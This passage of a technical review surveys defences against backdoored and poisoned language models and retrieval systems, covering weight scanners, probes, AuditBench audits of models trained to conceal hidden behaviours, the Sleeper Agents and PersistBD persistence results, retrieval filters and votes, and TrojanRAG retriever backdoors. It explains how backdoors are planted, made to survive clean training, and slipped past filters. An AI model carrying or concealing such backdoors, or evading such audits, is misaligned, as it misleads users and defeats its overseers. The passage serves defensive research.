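$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The Greek letters set the relative importance of the three terms. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the output becomes very predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the output differs from the model's normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

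The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 whose payload was a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because similar strings often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

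Bullwinkel and colleagues also report better results than two other scanners, ICLScan and BAIT. ICLScan, which must be given the payload in advance, found a third of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, while their scanner found all of them. The comparison with BAIT is less clear because BAIT was apparently scored on a slightly different set of models. Its reported detection rates of 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 correspond to 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, but the table lists 6, 12 and 12 models.

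The scanner needs the model's files, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that mark a model's origin. The tests covered only backdoors from fine-tuning. A model poisoned in pretraining, by a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions, may have much less poisoned text to repeat.

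*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a different backdoor. The trigger was an obsessive way of talking about a fictional franchise, and only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to it. The test used one generation setting instead of the scanner's 510, so it didn't evaluate the whole scanner, but it suggests that backdoors triggered by a style or attitude are harder to find this way. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions even harder cases, including triggers split across a conversation and a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model. The fine-tuning backdoor has no trigger string to reconstruct.

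Other scanners are at an earlier stage. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger using only a statistic calculated from the model's weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. However, the two models were small, with about 360 million parameters each. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the method can train the model so that another token ranks first.

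False alarms are a problem for the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). In its first test, on three backdoored and five clean models, it labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies that it couldn't connect to any harmful action. A company that scans hundreds of downloaded models would soon ignore that label.

### Probing and auditing the model

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) showed that probes can accurately distinguish a backdoored model's normal behaviour from its malicious behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that this requires prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't have. The objection is fair for tests before release, but on a live system a probe can run all the time, including when somebody uses the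 trigger, as long as the operator can read the model's activations.

A probe can still miss a backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a trigger that makes an 8B model switch to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal travelled separately from the model's normal processing of language, so a probe for French there would find nothing. *LLM Forensics* adds that the features that best detect a trigger don't necessarily control the payload, so the backdoor may still work after an operator switches them off.

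An auditor can also question the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. One correct guess counted as a success. The agent could always chat with the model, and the team measured how much various extra tools helped:

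| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| A change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools also used a second model to write many different prompts. Without the second model, they did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or change the model's internals did worse than these three, even though they need more access. Results also depended heavily on how the team trained the models. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

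Most of the 14 behaviours aren't backdoors. A model that flatters everybody, for example, has no trigger. The closest to a backdoor is a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the tools that use the model's internals helped. When the model was made to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. This is essentially the same method as the first step of the Microsoft scanner, and here it exposed a trigger that isn't a fixed string.

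*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that its method worked on all seven AuditBench models in its experiment. The researchers started with 13 models and kept only those that clearly showed the hidden behaviour when given suitable prompts. This selection makes the experiment cleaner, but the result doesn't show whether the method works on the six weaker cases.

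### Filtering words from the input

An operator can leave the model alone and try to remove the trigger from each request. ONION, the filter that Zhao and colleagues tried on poisoned demonstrations, deletes one word at a time and measures how much more natural the text becomes. For word $w_i$ in a text $x$, the score is

$$f_i = \mathrm{PPL}(x) - \mathrm{PPL}(x \setminus w_i)$$

where PPL is the perplexity under a small language model. A meaningless word in the middle of a sentence gets a high score, and the filter removes it. This works without any access to the main model, so it also suits customers of a closed one.

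In Zhao and colleagues' tests, however, ONION mostly missed fluent trigger sentences (the average ASR fell only from 94.3% to 87.0%), and it has the same problem when the backdoor is in the weights. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that attackers have moved from odd tokens to triggers that blend into normal requests. A voucher slogan for Halden kettles would look natural. With Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger, removing the company's name would also stop the agent from finding the user's files.

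Even an operator who knows the trigger can't rely on blocking it. The study of critical neurons found that other words also activated the backdoors it tested, wherever they appeared in the prompt. This loose matching also makes backdoors easier to find with the Microsoft scanner.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Two papers seem to disagree about whether further training removes a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues removed backdoors with 500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary of *Sleeper Agents*, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them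 harder to detect.

The experiments differed in both the backdoor and the later training, as did two studies from 2026:

| Study | Payload | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | A wrong label | 500 steps on general text | Backdoor removed |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Insecure code, or a fixed hostile sentence | Safety training | Backdoor survived |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency* | A command that uploads credentials | 3,000 steps on coding tasks, then reinforcement learning | 7–20% ASR left |
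| Bouger and colleagues, control run | Changes of language, mood or letter case, or a fixed sentence | 20 steps on general text | No effect |

Kandpal and colleagues used models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters and a random token as the trigger. In the largest model, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with each of 12 prompts not used in training. But 500 steps of further training removed it, however long the attacker had spent training it in. Pretraining such a model takes about 400,000 steps, so the defence takes very little compute by comparison.

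The way they planted the backdoor may have made it easier to remove. To protect the model's other abilities, they penalised changes to the weights. With $\theta$ as the original weights and $\hat\theta$ as the new ones, the attacker minimised

$$L_{\text{poison}}(\hat\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert$$

This keeps the backdoored model close to the clean one, so ordinary training may not have far to go to undo the change.

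*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* offers a more general explanation. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. After one step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$, it is approximately

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays. How long the backdoor lasts therefore depends on its initial strength and on how much clean training conflicts with it.

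Without the trigger, a backdoored model already gives good answers to the prompts used in safety training, so the training has little to correct and hardly changes the weights behind the backdoor. This probably explains much of why safety training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Adversarial training might even help the attacker. It penalises bad behaviour on prompts that resemble the trigger, which could teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger and not to the near misses that a scanner would try. Training on general web text is less targeted, but it keeps changing many weights at once and may damage the backdoor by accident.

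The 2026 results show that such damage isn't guaranteed. In the persistency paper's main tests, which kept the attacker's data strictly separate from the developer's, 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning cut the ASR from 100% to 8% for a 3B model, 20% for a 7B model and 7% for a 30B model. Some of the backdoor remained, even after six times as many steps as Kandpal and colleagues needed. Reinforcement learning then changed these rates by no more than one percentage point.

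An attacker can also prepare the model so that its backdoor is more likely to survive this treatment. The paper's method, PersistBD, trains a backdoored model further before release, so that the backdoor is stronger and conflicts less with clean training. On the 7B model, the attack success rate was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% for the backdoor without this extra training.

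The 30B model is a less convincing threat. The clean version solved 33.7% of a set of software problems, but the backdoored versions solved only 5.3 to 6.7% before the developer did anything to them. A developer who ran that test before adopting the model would have noticed something was badly wrong.

People who can only send prompts to a model have fewer options. Kandpal and colleagues found that the prompts that gave the best accuracy also tended to make the backdoor work better. Demonstrations that contained the trigger with correct labels weakened the backdoor, especially in smaller models, but the defender must first find the trigger, which is harder than writing the demonstrations.

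### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Removing a backdoor is much easier once the trigger is known. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in models from three families. Training for 20 steps on web text was usually enough to remove a backdoor when 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation. The same training without the trigger, on about 84 million tokens of clean text, did not remove any of the backdoors.

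Removing one backdoor sometimes weakened others. On Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one, and so did removing the backdoors that changed letter case. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope that this would also remove an attacker's backdoor.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tried a similar plan on backdoors that unlock harmful answers. They first compared how different triggers changed a model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style. They then planted a dummy backdoor with 200 examples and trained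 the model to refuse when the dummy trigger appeared. This substantially reduced the ASR of the unknown backdoor in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

However, the defender has to guess the attacker's goal. A dummy backdoor that unlocks harmful answers may not help remove one that recommends Halden kettles. Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoors, but those that output a fixed sentence kept an ASR near 100%. The Microsoft scanner finds backdoors with fixed payloads most easily, so a developer could scan for them first, train the model to ignore any trigger the scan finds, and use dummy backdoors against the rest. Neither paper tests this combination.

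### Why clean weights prove nothing about the context

None of these methods would find a Halden review in the shop's document collection. Any check that uses only the weights computes some function $S(\theta)$. An inference-time backdoor doesn't change $\theta$, so even a better scanner would give the same result as before the attack.

The other defences fail for related reasons. Filtering the training data can't catch the poison because it was never there. The Microsoft scanner runs the model without the shop's prompt and documents, so even the correct slogan would have no effect. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the new model still reads the poisoned text.

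A tester could load the shop's full prompt before trying triggers, but reading the prompt would be quicker. With retrieved documents, the tester would have to test the whole system, including the retriever and the collection, because the poison reaches the model only when a query retrieves it. Some defences examine a model's activations while it processes retrieved text, but they do so to detect poison in the text, not a backdoor in the weights.

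## Finding poisoned documents and limiting their effect

A poisoned document is text that people can read. The shop can log which documents its assistant retrieved for each answer, find the one behind a bad recommendation and delete it. Nobody can trace and delete a backdoor spread over billions of weights this way. But reading a document doesn't reveal whether it is poisoned, because a review falsely claiming that Halden won every laboratory test looks just like an honest review of a kettle that did.

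Tran and colleagues sort the defences by whether they act at retrieval, at reranking, at generation, or afterwards, when somebody traces a wrong answer to its source. The system handles a customer's question in the same order.

### Splitting and masking documents at retrieval

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) presents two defences that change how the retriever scores documents. RAGPart relies on the fact that a fragment of a document usually gets a vector close to that of the whole document. Some retrievers learn this directly, because their training treats a random excerpt as equivalent to the full text.

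RAGPart cuts each document into $N$ fragments $d_1, \dots, d_N$, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors of every possible group $S$ of $k$ fragments:

$$e_S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} E(d_i)$$

With $N = 5$ and $k = 3$, each document has ten such groups. The retriever runs ten searches, one for each grouping, and gives the model the documents that appear in the most result lists. If the attacker's retrieval string sits in one fragment, it makes up at most a third of any average.

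Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that one poisoned fragment isn't enough to spoil a group, but two are. If the document has $n_p$ poisoned fragments, adding up the groups that contain $j = 2, 3, \dots$ of them gives the number of spoiled groups:

$$\sum_{j=2}^{k} \binom{n_p}{j}\binom{N-n_p}{k-j}$$

Assume that a group is spoiled when it contains at least two poisoned fragments. For $N = 5$ and $k = 3$, two poisoned fragments then spoil three of the ten groups and three spoil seven, so a majority vote should withstand two. This is not guaranteed, because the two-fragment rule is only an assumption. The retriever also returns several documents, so a poisoned one can reach the top five without ranking first.

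RAGMask tries to find the tokens that caused a document to be retrieved. It retrieves more documents than it needs, hides a few tokens at a time in each one, and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If hiding a group of tokens lowers the similarity by more than a threshold $\delta$, RAGMask removes them. It then ranks the documents again without the removed tokens. This assumes that a poisoned document ranks highly because of a small number of tokens.

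To test both methods, Pathmanathan and colleagues took documents that had nothing to do with a question and added text that made the retriever return them. They counted an attack as successful if at least one poisoned document came back, and they didn't generate answers. These are the results for Contriever on Natural Questions, with $k = 3$ for RAGPart:

| | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
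| ASR, question copied into the document | 78% | 3% | 4% |
| ASR, tokens optimised with gradients | 87% | 0% | 7% |
| ASR, fluent rewrite by a trained model | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| Questions with a useful document retrieved, no attack | 78% | 54% | 69% |

With RAGPart, nearly a third of the questions that used to get a useful document no longer did, though the paper calls the loss of utility minimal. With another retriever, ANCE, the share of questions that got a useful document fell from 55% to 18%.

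RAGMask looks better, although its 69% was measured with one-token masks and its attack success rates (ASRs) with ten-token masks. A separate test on FiQA, a set of financial questions, used the same settings for both measures. With 25-token masks and $\delta = 0.05$, the ASR of the fluent attack fell from 95% to 9%, while the share of questions with a useful document fell only from 74% to 71%. At the loosest threshold, the results were identical for every mask length, so RAGMask had probably removed nothing, yet the ASR was 57% instead of 95%. Some of the reported improvement may therefore not come from masking.

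RAGPart may also be more complicated than it needs to be. Averaging all five fragments requires only one search and no voting, and it gave an ASR of 7% in the FiQA test. The version with ten searches gave 14% and found useful documents equally often.

The paper estimates how much computation the methods need but doesn't time either one. Using ten groups means comparing ten times as many vectors. RAGMask has to run the retriever's encoder again for every masked version of a document, so masking 20 candidates of 200 tokens, ten tokens at a time, would take 400 extra runs per question. These runs can happen in parallel, and the encoder is small compared with a language model.

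Neither method can do much about a false document on the right subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a text that puts Mount Everest in Spain, which any retriever will rank as relevant to a question about where Everest is. RefineRAG's fluent passages would probably get through for the same reason. These methods may be better at stopping a backdoor, though the experiments included no triggers. A Halden review that has to be retrieved whenever the slogan appears, even in a question about toasters, depends on wording rather than subject, and these methods test wording.

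### Filtering the retrieved documents

After the retriever returns candidate documents, a filter can remove suspicious ones before the model reads them. The filter can compare the documents with each other and drop the outliers, or judge each document by itself.

FilterRAG, a method that Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) present in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, judges each document separately. A small language model first answers the question $q$ from one document $d$ alone, giving an answer $a$. The filter then calculates

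$$\text{density}(d) = \frac{\text{occurrences in } d \text{ of words similar to those in } q \text{ or } a}{\text{number of different words in } d}$$

and discards the document if the result is 0.2 or more. The reasoning is that a planted text has to match the question and push an answer in very little space, while an honest text usually covers other things too. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, trains a classifier on this density and other features such as perplexity.

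On Natural Questions with GPT-4, ML-FilterRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) from 87% to 3%. The attacker's answer appeared in 2% of cases even without an attack, so the filter removed almost all of the attack's effect. Accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 83.3% for a system that was not attacked. The smallest such gap in the paper's results was 0.2 points, although its conclusion gives 0.2% as the maximum. With Llama 3 generating the answers on HotpotQA, the gap was 12.4 points.

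The test was also easier for the filter than a real attack. The filter always received two poisoned documents and two clean ones, and the answering model needed two, so a perfect filter would always have had enough clean text to pass on. In the main PoisonedRAG test, by contrast, planted texts made up nearly all the retrieved texts.

Density is a questionable sign of poison. "Paris is the capital of France" consists entirely of words from the question and the answer, so it scores 1 under the formula, five times the threshold. A legitimate, concise product sheet could exceed it too. The results are also sensitive to the threshold. On MS MARCO, lowering it to 0.1 cut the ASR from 9% to 5% but reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 62.4%.

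*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. The first uses a second embedding model to compute new vectors for the top 50 documents, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second discards any document whose opening words largely repeat the question. In the third, a language model answers the question without using the documents, then discards any that clearly contradict its answer. Because the third check is slow, the recommended setup uses it only when the first two disagree.

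The main test used GPT-3.5 and five black-box PoisonedRAG texts per question:

| Benchmark | ASR: no defence | ASR: TRIS | Accuracy: no attack | Accuracy: attack, no defence | Accuracy: attack, TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 13% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 32% | 76% |

Almost all of this protection comes from the second check, which by itself reduced the ASR on Natural Questions to 4%, while clustering alone left it at 33%. The second check works well because black-box PoisonedRAG texts begin with a copy of the question. Bin Munir and colleagues report that the second embedding model made no significant difference compared with reusing the retriever's own vectors.

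Other attacks got past the filter more often. Against white-box texts, the first two checks lowered the ASR only from about 74% to 53%, and adding the third lowered it to 27.8%. The team also tested an attacker who knew the filter's general design and adapted to it. The ASR was 45% without a defence, 32% with the first two checks and 15% with all three. The third check also raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question, compared with about a hundredth of a second for the first two. Few customers would wait that long for an answer. The team didn't test an attacker who also knew the exact models and thresholds.

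TRIS failed when the system retrieved only five documents, with an ASR of 85 to 93%. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the clustering, which is unreliable with so few documents. Another likely cause is a safety feature that passes on the original documents, with a warning in the log, if the filter rejects all of them. Five planted texts can fill all five places, and if the filter rejected them all, this feature would restore them.

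Both teams measured their filter's accuracy on questions under attack, so the figures don't cover the untargeted questions that most of the shop's customers ask. A filter could still remove useful documents retrieved for those questions.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, is designed to limit the effect of poisoned passages without identifying them. The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, reading only that passage. The software then combines the answers using keywords that occur in enough of them, on the same principle as a simple vote.

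A planted passage can influence only the answer that the model gives while reading it, so $m$ planted passages control at most $m$ votes. Let $v$ be the number of votes for the right answer from honest passages, and $u$ the number for the most popular wrong answer, also from honest passages. The right answer is certain to win if

$$v > u + m$$

Suppose a customer asks an assistant which kettle boils a litre fastest. The right answer is Marlow, but an attacker wants the assistant to say Halden. The assistant retrieves five passages, and any that don't answer the question don't count in the vote.

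| Honest, with the answer | Honest, without the answer | Planted | Marlow | Halden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Marlow |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Marlow |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Halden |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Halden |

With the defences in the first two rows, nothing the attacker writes can change the result, whether it is a fluent lie, an optimised string or a hidden instruction, even if he knows exactly how the defence works. None of the filters offers this guarantee. But the guarantee does not limit how many planted passages the retriever will return, and PoisonedRAG often fills all five places.

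A majority of unpoisoned passages isn't enough either, since Halden wins with three of five unpoisoned in the fourth row and four of five in the last. The last row can occur even when the collection contains the answer. For example, if one passage lists boiling times per cup and another gives the size of the cup, neither answers the question by itself. Pathmanathan and colleagues also object that RobustRAG needs several retrieved passages that are each sufficient to answer the question.

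Phantom's backdoor, by contrast, uses a single planted passage per trigger, so the vote should work well against it. But when the payload is an action, such as emailing private documents, a model with access to email may carry it out while reading the passage, before any vote takes place. The operator would have to switch off such tools until the answers have been combined.

Bin Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG for comparison, but their results are hard to use. With majority voting on HotpotQA, they got an ASR of 1% and an accuracy of 5% in the 100-question test, but 13.3% and 53.3% when they repeated it with 30 questions. They say they couldn't reconcile the two results. The best setting in the smaller test had an ASR of 6.7% and an accuracy of 36.7% on Natural Questions, and an ASR of 3.3% and an accuracy of 66.7% on HotpotQA. The vote evidently blocks most of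 the attack, but it's unclear from these results how much it reduces accuracy.

It takes more computing. The same team counted 31 to 36 model calls per question. An operator can generate the separate answers in parallel, which limits the delay but doesn't reduce the total computing needed.

### Looking for signs of poison inside the model

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) lets the model read all the retrieved documents and checks its activations for signs that poison has affected the answer. It records the activations in every layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. A small neural network learns to place recordings from correct answers close together and far from those of poisoned answers. For a new question, RevPRAG compares the recording with 100 labelled examples and uses the label of the most similar one.

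On five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the detector caught 97.0 to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7.0% of correct ones. It worked about as well when only one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned, a case where any method that checks for agreement between planted texts would fail. Each check took about 0.002 seconds.

RevPRAG only flags suspect answers, so it has no ASR after defence. If the system withheld every flagged answer, a 98% detection rate would let about 2% of otherwise successful attacks reach the user. In the other cases, the user would get no answer unless the system tried again with different documents.

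The detector may have learned to recognise something other than poison. In its training data, the model answered correctly after reading accurate text and gave the attacker's wrong answer after reading poisoned text. The detector could separate these groups by recognising wrong answers, or conflicts with what the model had learned before. If it relies on conflicts, it might also flag accurate new documents, such as a shop's updated returns policy. The paper doesn't test such cases, or attackers who adapt to the detector. RevPRAG also needs the model's activations, which customers of a closed model can't see, though the provider could run the check for them.

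### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant praised a Halden kettle that leaks. If the shop has logged the exact question and the documents retrieved for it, only a handful of texts could be responsible. The obvious test is to remove one document at a time and see how much less likely the answer becomes. For an answer $y$ and retrieved documents $R$, the influence of document $d$ is

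$$I(d) = \log p_\theta(y \mid q, R) - \log p_\theta(y \mid q, R \setminus \{d\})$$

This works well for a single planted passage. If the attacker has planted five texts that make the same claim, removing any one of them changes little because the other four remain, so each one looks harmless. The investigator then has to remove documents in groups.

RAGForensics starts from an answer that someone has reported as wrong and prompts a language model to identify which of the retrieved texts are poisoned. The operator can then delete those texts from the collection.

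*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that does not need a complaint to start. Before the model answers, TRACE uses gradients to find the words in each document that most strongly push the model towards an answer. If the same words turn up in several documents, it checks their influence again and then raises an alarm. Those words often contain the answer the attacker wanted, so the investigator can search for it in the rest of the collection.

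Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on three benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE detected 95 to 99% of the attacks in about 1.2 seconds per question, while RAGForensics detected 92 to 96% in about nine seconds. They left false alarms out of this comparison and used a setting that favours detecting attacks over avoiding false alarms. At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected 88.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean questions.

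To trace a backdoor, the investigator must also repeat the customer's message word for word, because a tidied-up version without the slogan won't retrieve the planted review. This requires a log of the exact messages, not just summaries of conversations.

### When the poison doesn't stand out

The table lists each defence's results on Natural Questions unless noted otherwise. The researchers used different models, attacks and measures, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

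| Defence | What it assumes about the poison | ASR before and after | Effect on normal use | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGPart | It sits in a few fragments of a document | 78% to 3% (poison retrieved) | Useful document found: 78% to 54% | Not timed |
| RAGMask | A few tokens account for its rank | 78% to 4% (poison retrieved) | Useful document found: 78% to 69% | Not timed |
| ML-FilterRAG | It repeats the question and answer densely | 87% to 3% | Accuracy 83.3% to 81.0%, measured under attack | One small-model run per document |
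| TRIS, first two checks | It is outside the main cluster or copies the question | 67% to 3% | Accuracy 76% to 74%, measured under attack | About 0.01 seconds |
| RobustRAG, simplified | It has fewer votes than the right answer | 67% to 2% | Accuracy 76% to 63%, measured under attack | 31 to 36 model calls in total |
| RevPRAG | It leaves a mark in the activations | Detects 98–99% | Flags 0.6–1.9% of correct answers | About 0.002 seconds |
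| TRACE, three benchmarks | Several texts push the same answer | Detects 88% | Flags 13% of clean questions | About 1 to 9 seconds |

Most of these methods work only if the poisoned documents are a minority of those retrieved or look different from clean ones. The clustering step in TRIS and the vote in RobustRAG require them to be a minority. RAGMask and FilterRAG can catch poisoned documents even when every retrieved document is poisoned, but only if the documents have the feature that the method tests for.

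TRACE makes the opposite assumption from TRIS. If four of five documents agree, TRIS will probably keep them because they form the largest cluster, while TRACE may raise an alarm because they agree. Either assumption can be right, since genuine sources agree when a fact is well established, and planted texts agree because one person wrote them all. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on 17 questions where at least three genuine documents supported the right answer, and its false alarm rate rose from 13% to 39%. They state that TRACE can't distinguish agreement among genuine documents from agreement among planted ones.

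No fixed number of agreeing sources is safe in general, because an attacker who can post one review can often post six. The cost of extra accounts protects the shop here more than any calculation on the text. If the shop counted all reviews from one account, or all pages from one website, as a single vote, the attacker would need independent accounts or sites as well as more text.

### Questions with few honest sources

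A majority vote also fails when few documents cover the topic. As with Germain's hot-dog title, little has been written about a kettle released last week. The collection may hold one product sheet and no independent tests, so an attacker who adds two reviews has the majority.

Retrieving more documents doesn't help with such a question, since the extra ones will be about something else. They would add no answers to the vote. They could even form the largest group in a cluster analysis, and the filter would then discard the only relevant text along with the poison.

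Checking documents against the model's own knowledge fails too, because people use retrieval mainly for things the model doesn't know. Bin Munir and colleagues tested TRIS on ten questions about events after the model's training. Its third check abstained every time, so it did no harm but gave no protection. The other two checks still removed all 30 planted texts, but nothing else would stop an attacker who avoids the signs they detect.

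The assistant could refuse to answer unless two independent sources agree. That would block many false claims, but also a lot of ordinary information, such as a kettle's weight, which is often given only in the manufacturer's sheet. Telling the customer that a claim comes from a single review withholds less information and at least lets him judge the claim himself.

### Triggers that rarely expose the poison

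The researchers tested all of these defences on attacks without a trigger. A defence that runs on every question can still catch an attack with one, because when a customer types the slogan and the retriever returns the planted review, the filter or the vote runs on that question too.

The difficulty is the number of false alarms in the meantime. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 questions retrieve a poisoned document. A detector with RevPRAG's typical rates, 98% detection and 1% false alarms, would flag all or nearly all of the 10, plus about 100 harmless answers. TRACE at its balanced setting would find about 9 and flag some 1,300 harmless questions. In general, with a share $\pi$ of poisoned questions, a detection rate $r$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

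$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

This comes to about 9% for the first detector and less than 1% for the second. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a screening step before a closer check, and advise against letting it block answers by itself.

An operator could also search the retrieval log for documents that come up for unrelated questions sharing a phrase. A review planted for the slogan would come up for questions about kettles, toasters and delivery times that have only the slogan in common, while a genuine kettle review would come up for questions about kettles. The search would take little compute and wouldn't slow down any answers. But the pattern shows only after several triggered questions, so the first few customers would still get the bad advice.

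## Attacks that use both routes, and defences that cover both

An operator who scans the language model and filters the documents can still miss a backdoor. It may be in the retriever, or an attacker may split it between a model and a document so that neither is harmful alone.

### A retriever trained to find planted text

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who publishes a retriever and a document collection as a ready-made package. The victim connects the package to his own language model, which the attacker never modifies.

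The attacker adds the trigger to a sample of ordinary questions and has GPT-4 write five passages in support of a wrong answer to each. Training then moves each triggered question towards its planted passages in the retriever's vector space and away from other passages. In simplified form, for a planted passage $d^*$ and a set $C$ of passages that includes it, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\sigma(E(q \oplus t), E(d^*))/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{d \in C} \exp\big(\sigma(E(q \oplus t), E(d))/\alpha\big)}$$

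where $\alpha$ is a constant. The retriever also trains on clean questions with their genuine passages, so ordinary searches keep working.

An attacker who trains the retriever can choose from far more triggers than one using Phantom, who has to accept the retriever as it is. Cheng and colleagues used odd strings as triggers, but also a polite opening phrase that people type anyway. The Halden slogan would probably work too.

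The Natural Questions experiment used 1,200 poisoned questions and 6,000 planted passages in a collection of about 5.2 million. With the polite phrase as the trigger, four open models of about 7B parameters gave the attacker's answer 83.5 to 89.0% of the time. With a clean system, three of them gave that answer at most 5% of the time, but ChatGLM gave it 57% of the time, so the attack added much less for that model. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded only 61 to 67% of the time. Clean accuracy on Natural Questions rose slightly for three models and fell by about six points for Gemma.

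A victim who keeps the retriever but uses his own documents gets rid of the planted passages. Replacing only the retriever may leave him worse off, because the passages are about the questions they were written for, and a clean retriever might return them even without the trigger. The backdoor would then become ordinary corpus poisoning. The experiments don't test this, because their clean system contained no planted passages.

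### A backdoored retriever with clean documents

Using one's own documents doesn't always prevent an attack either. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), the attacker supplies only the retriever, which the victim uses to search a clean collection. The target is an agent that can search several times before it answers. Each search includes the user's original question, so a trigger in the question reaches the retriever every time.

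The retriever was trained on 27,500 clean examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones. In one version, the trigger made it return irrelevant passages, and the agent's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answer and the correct one, was 18.8 to 30.9 points lower than without the trigger. On questions without the trigger, the score stayed within two points of the score with the original retriever. Another version made the agent keep searching, which increased the time per question by 80 to 126% at the strongest setting.

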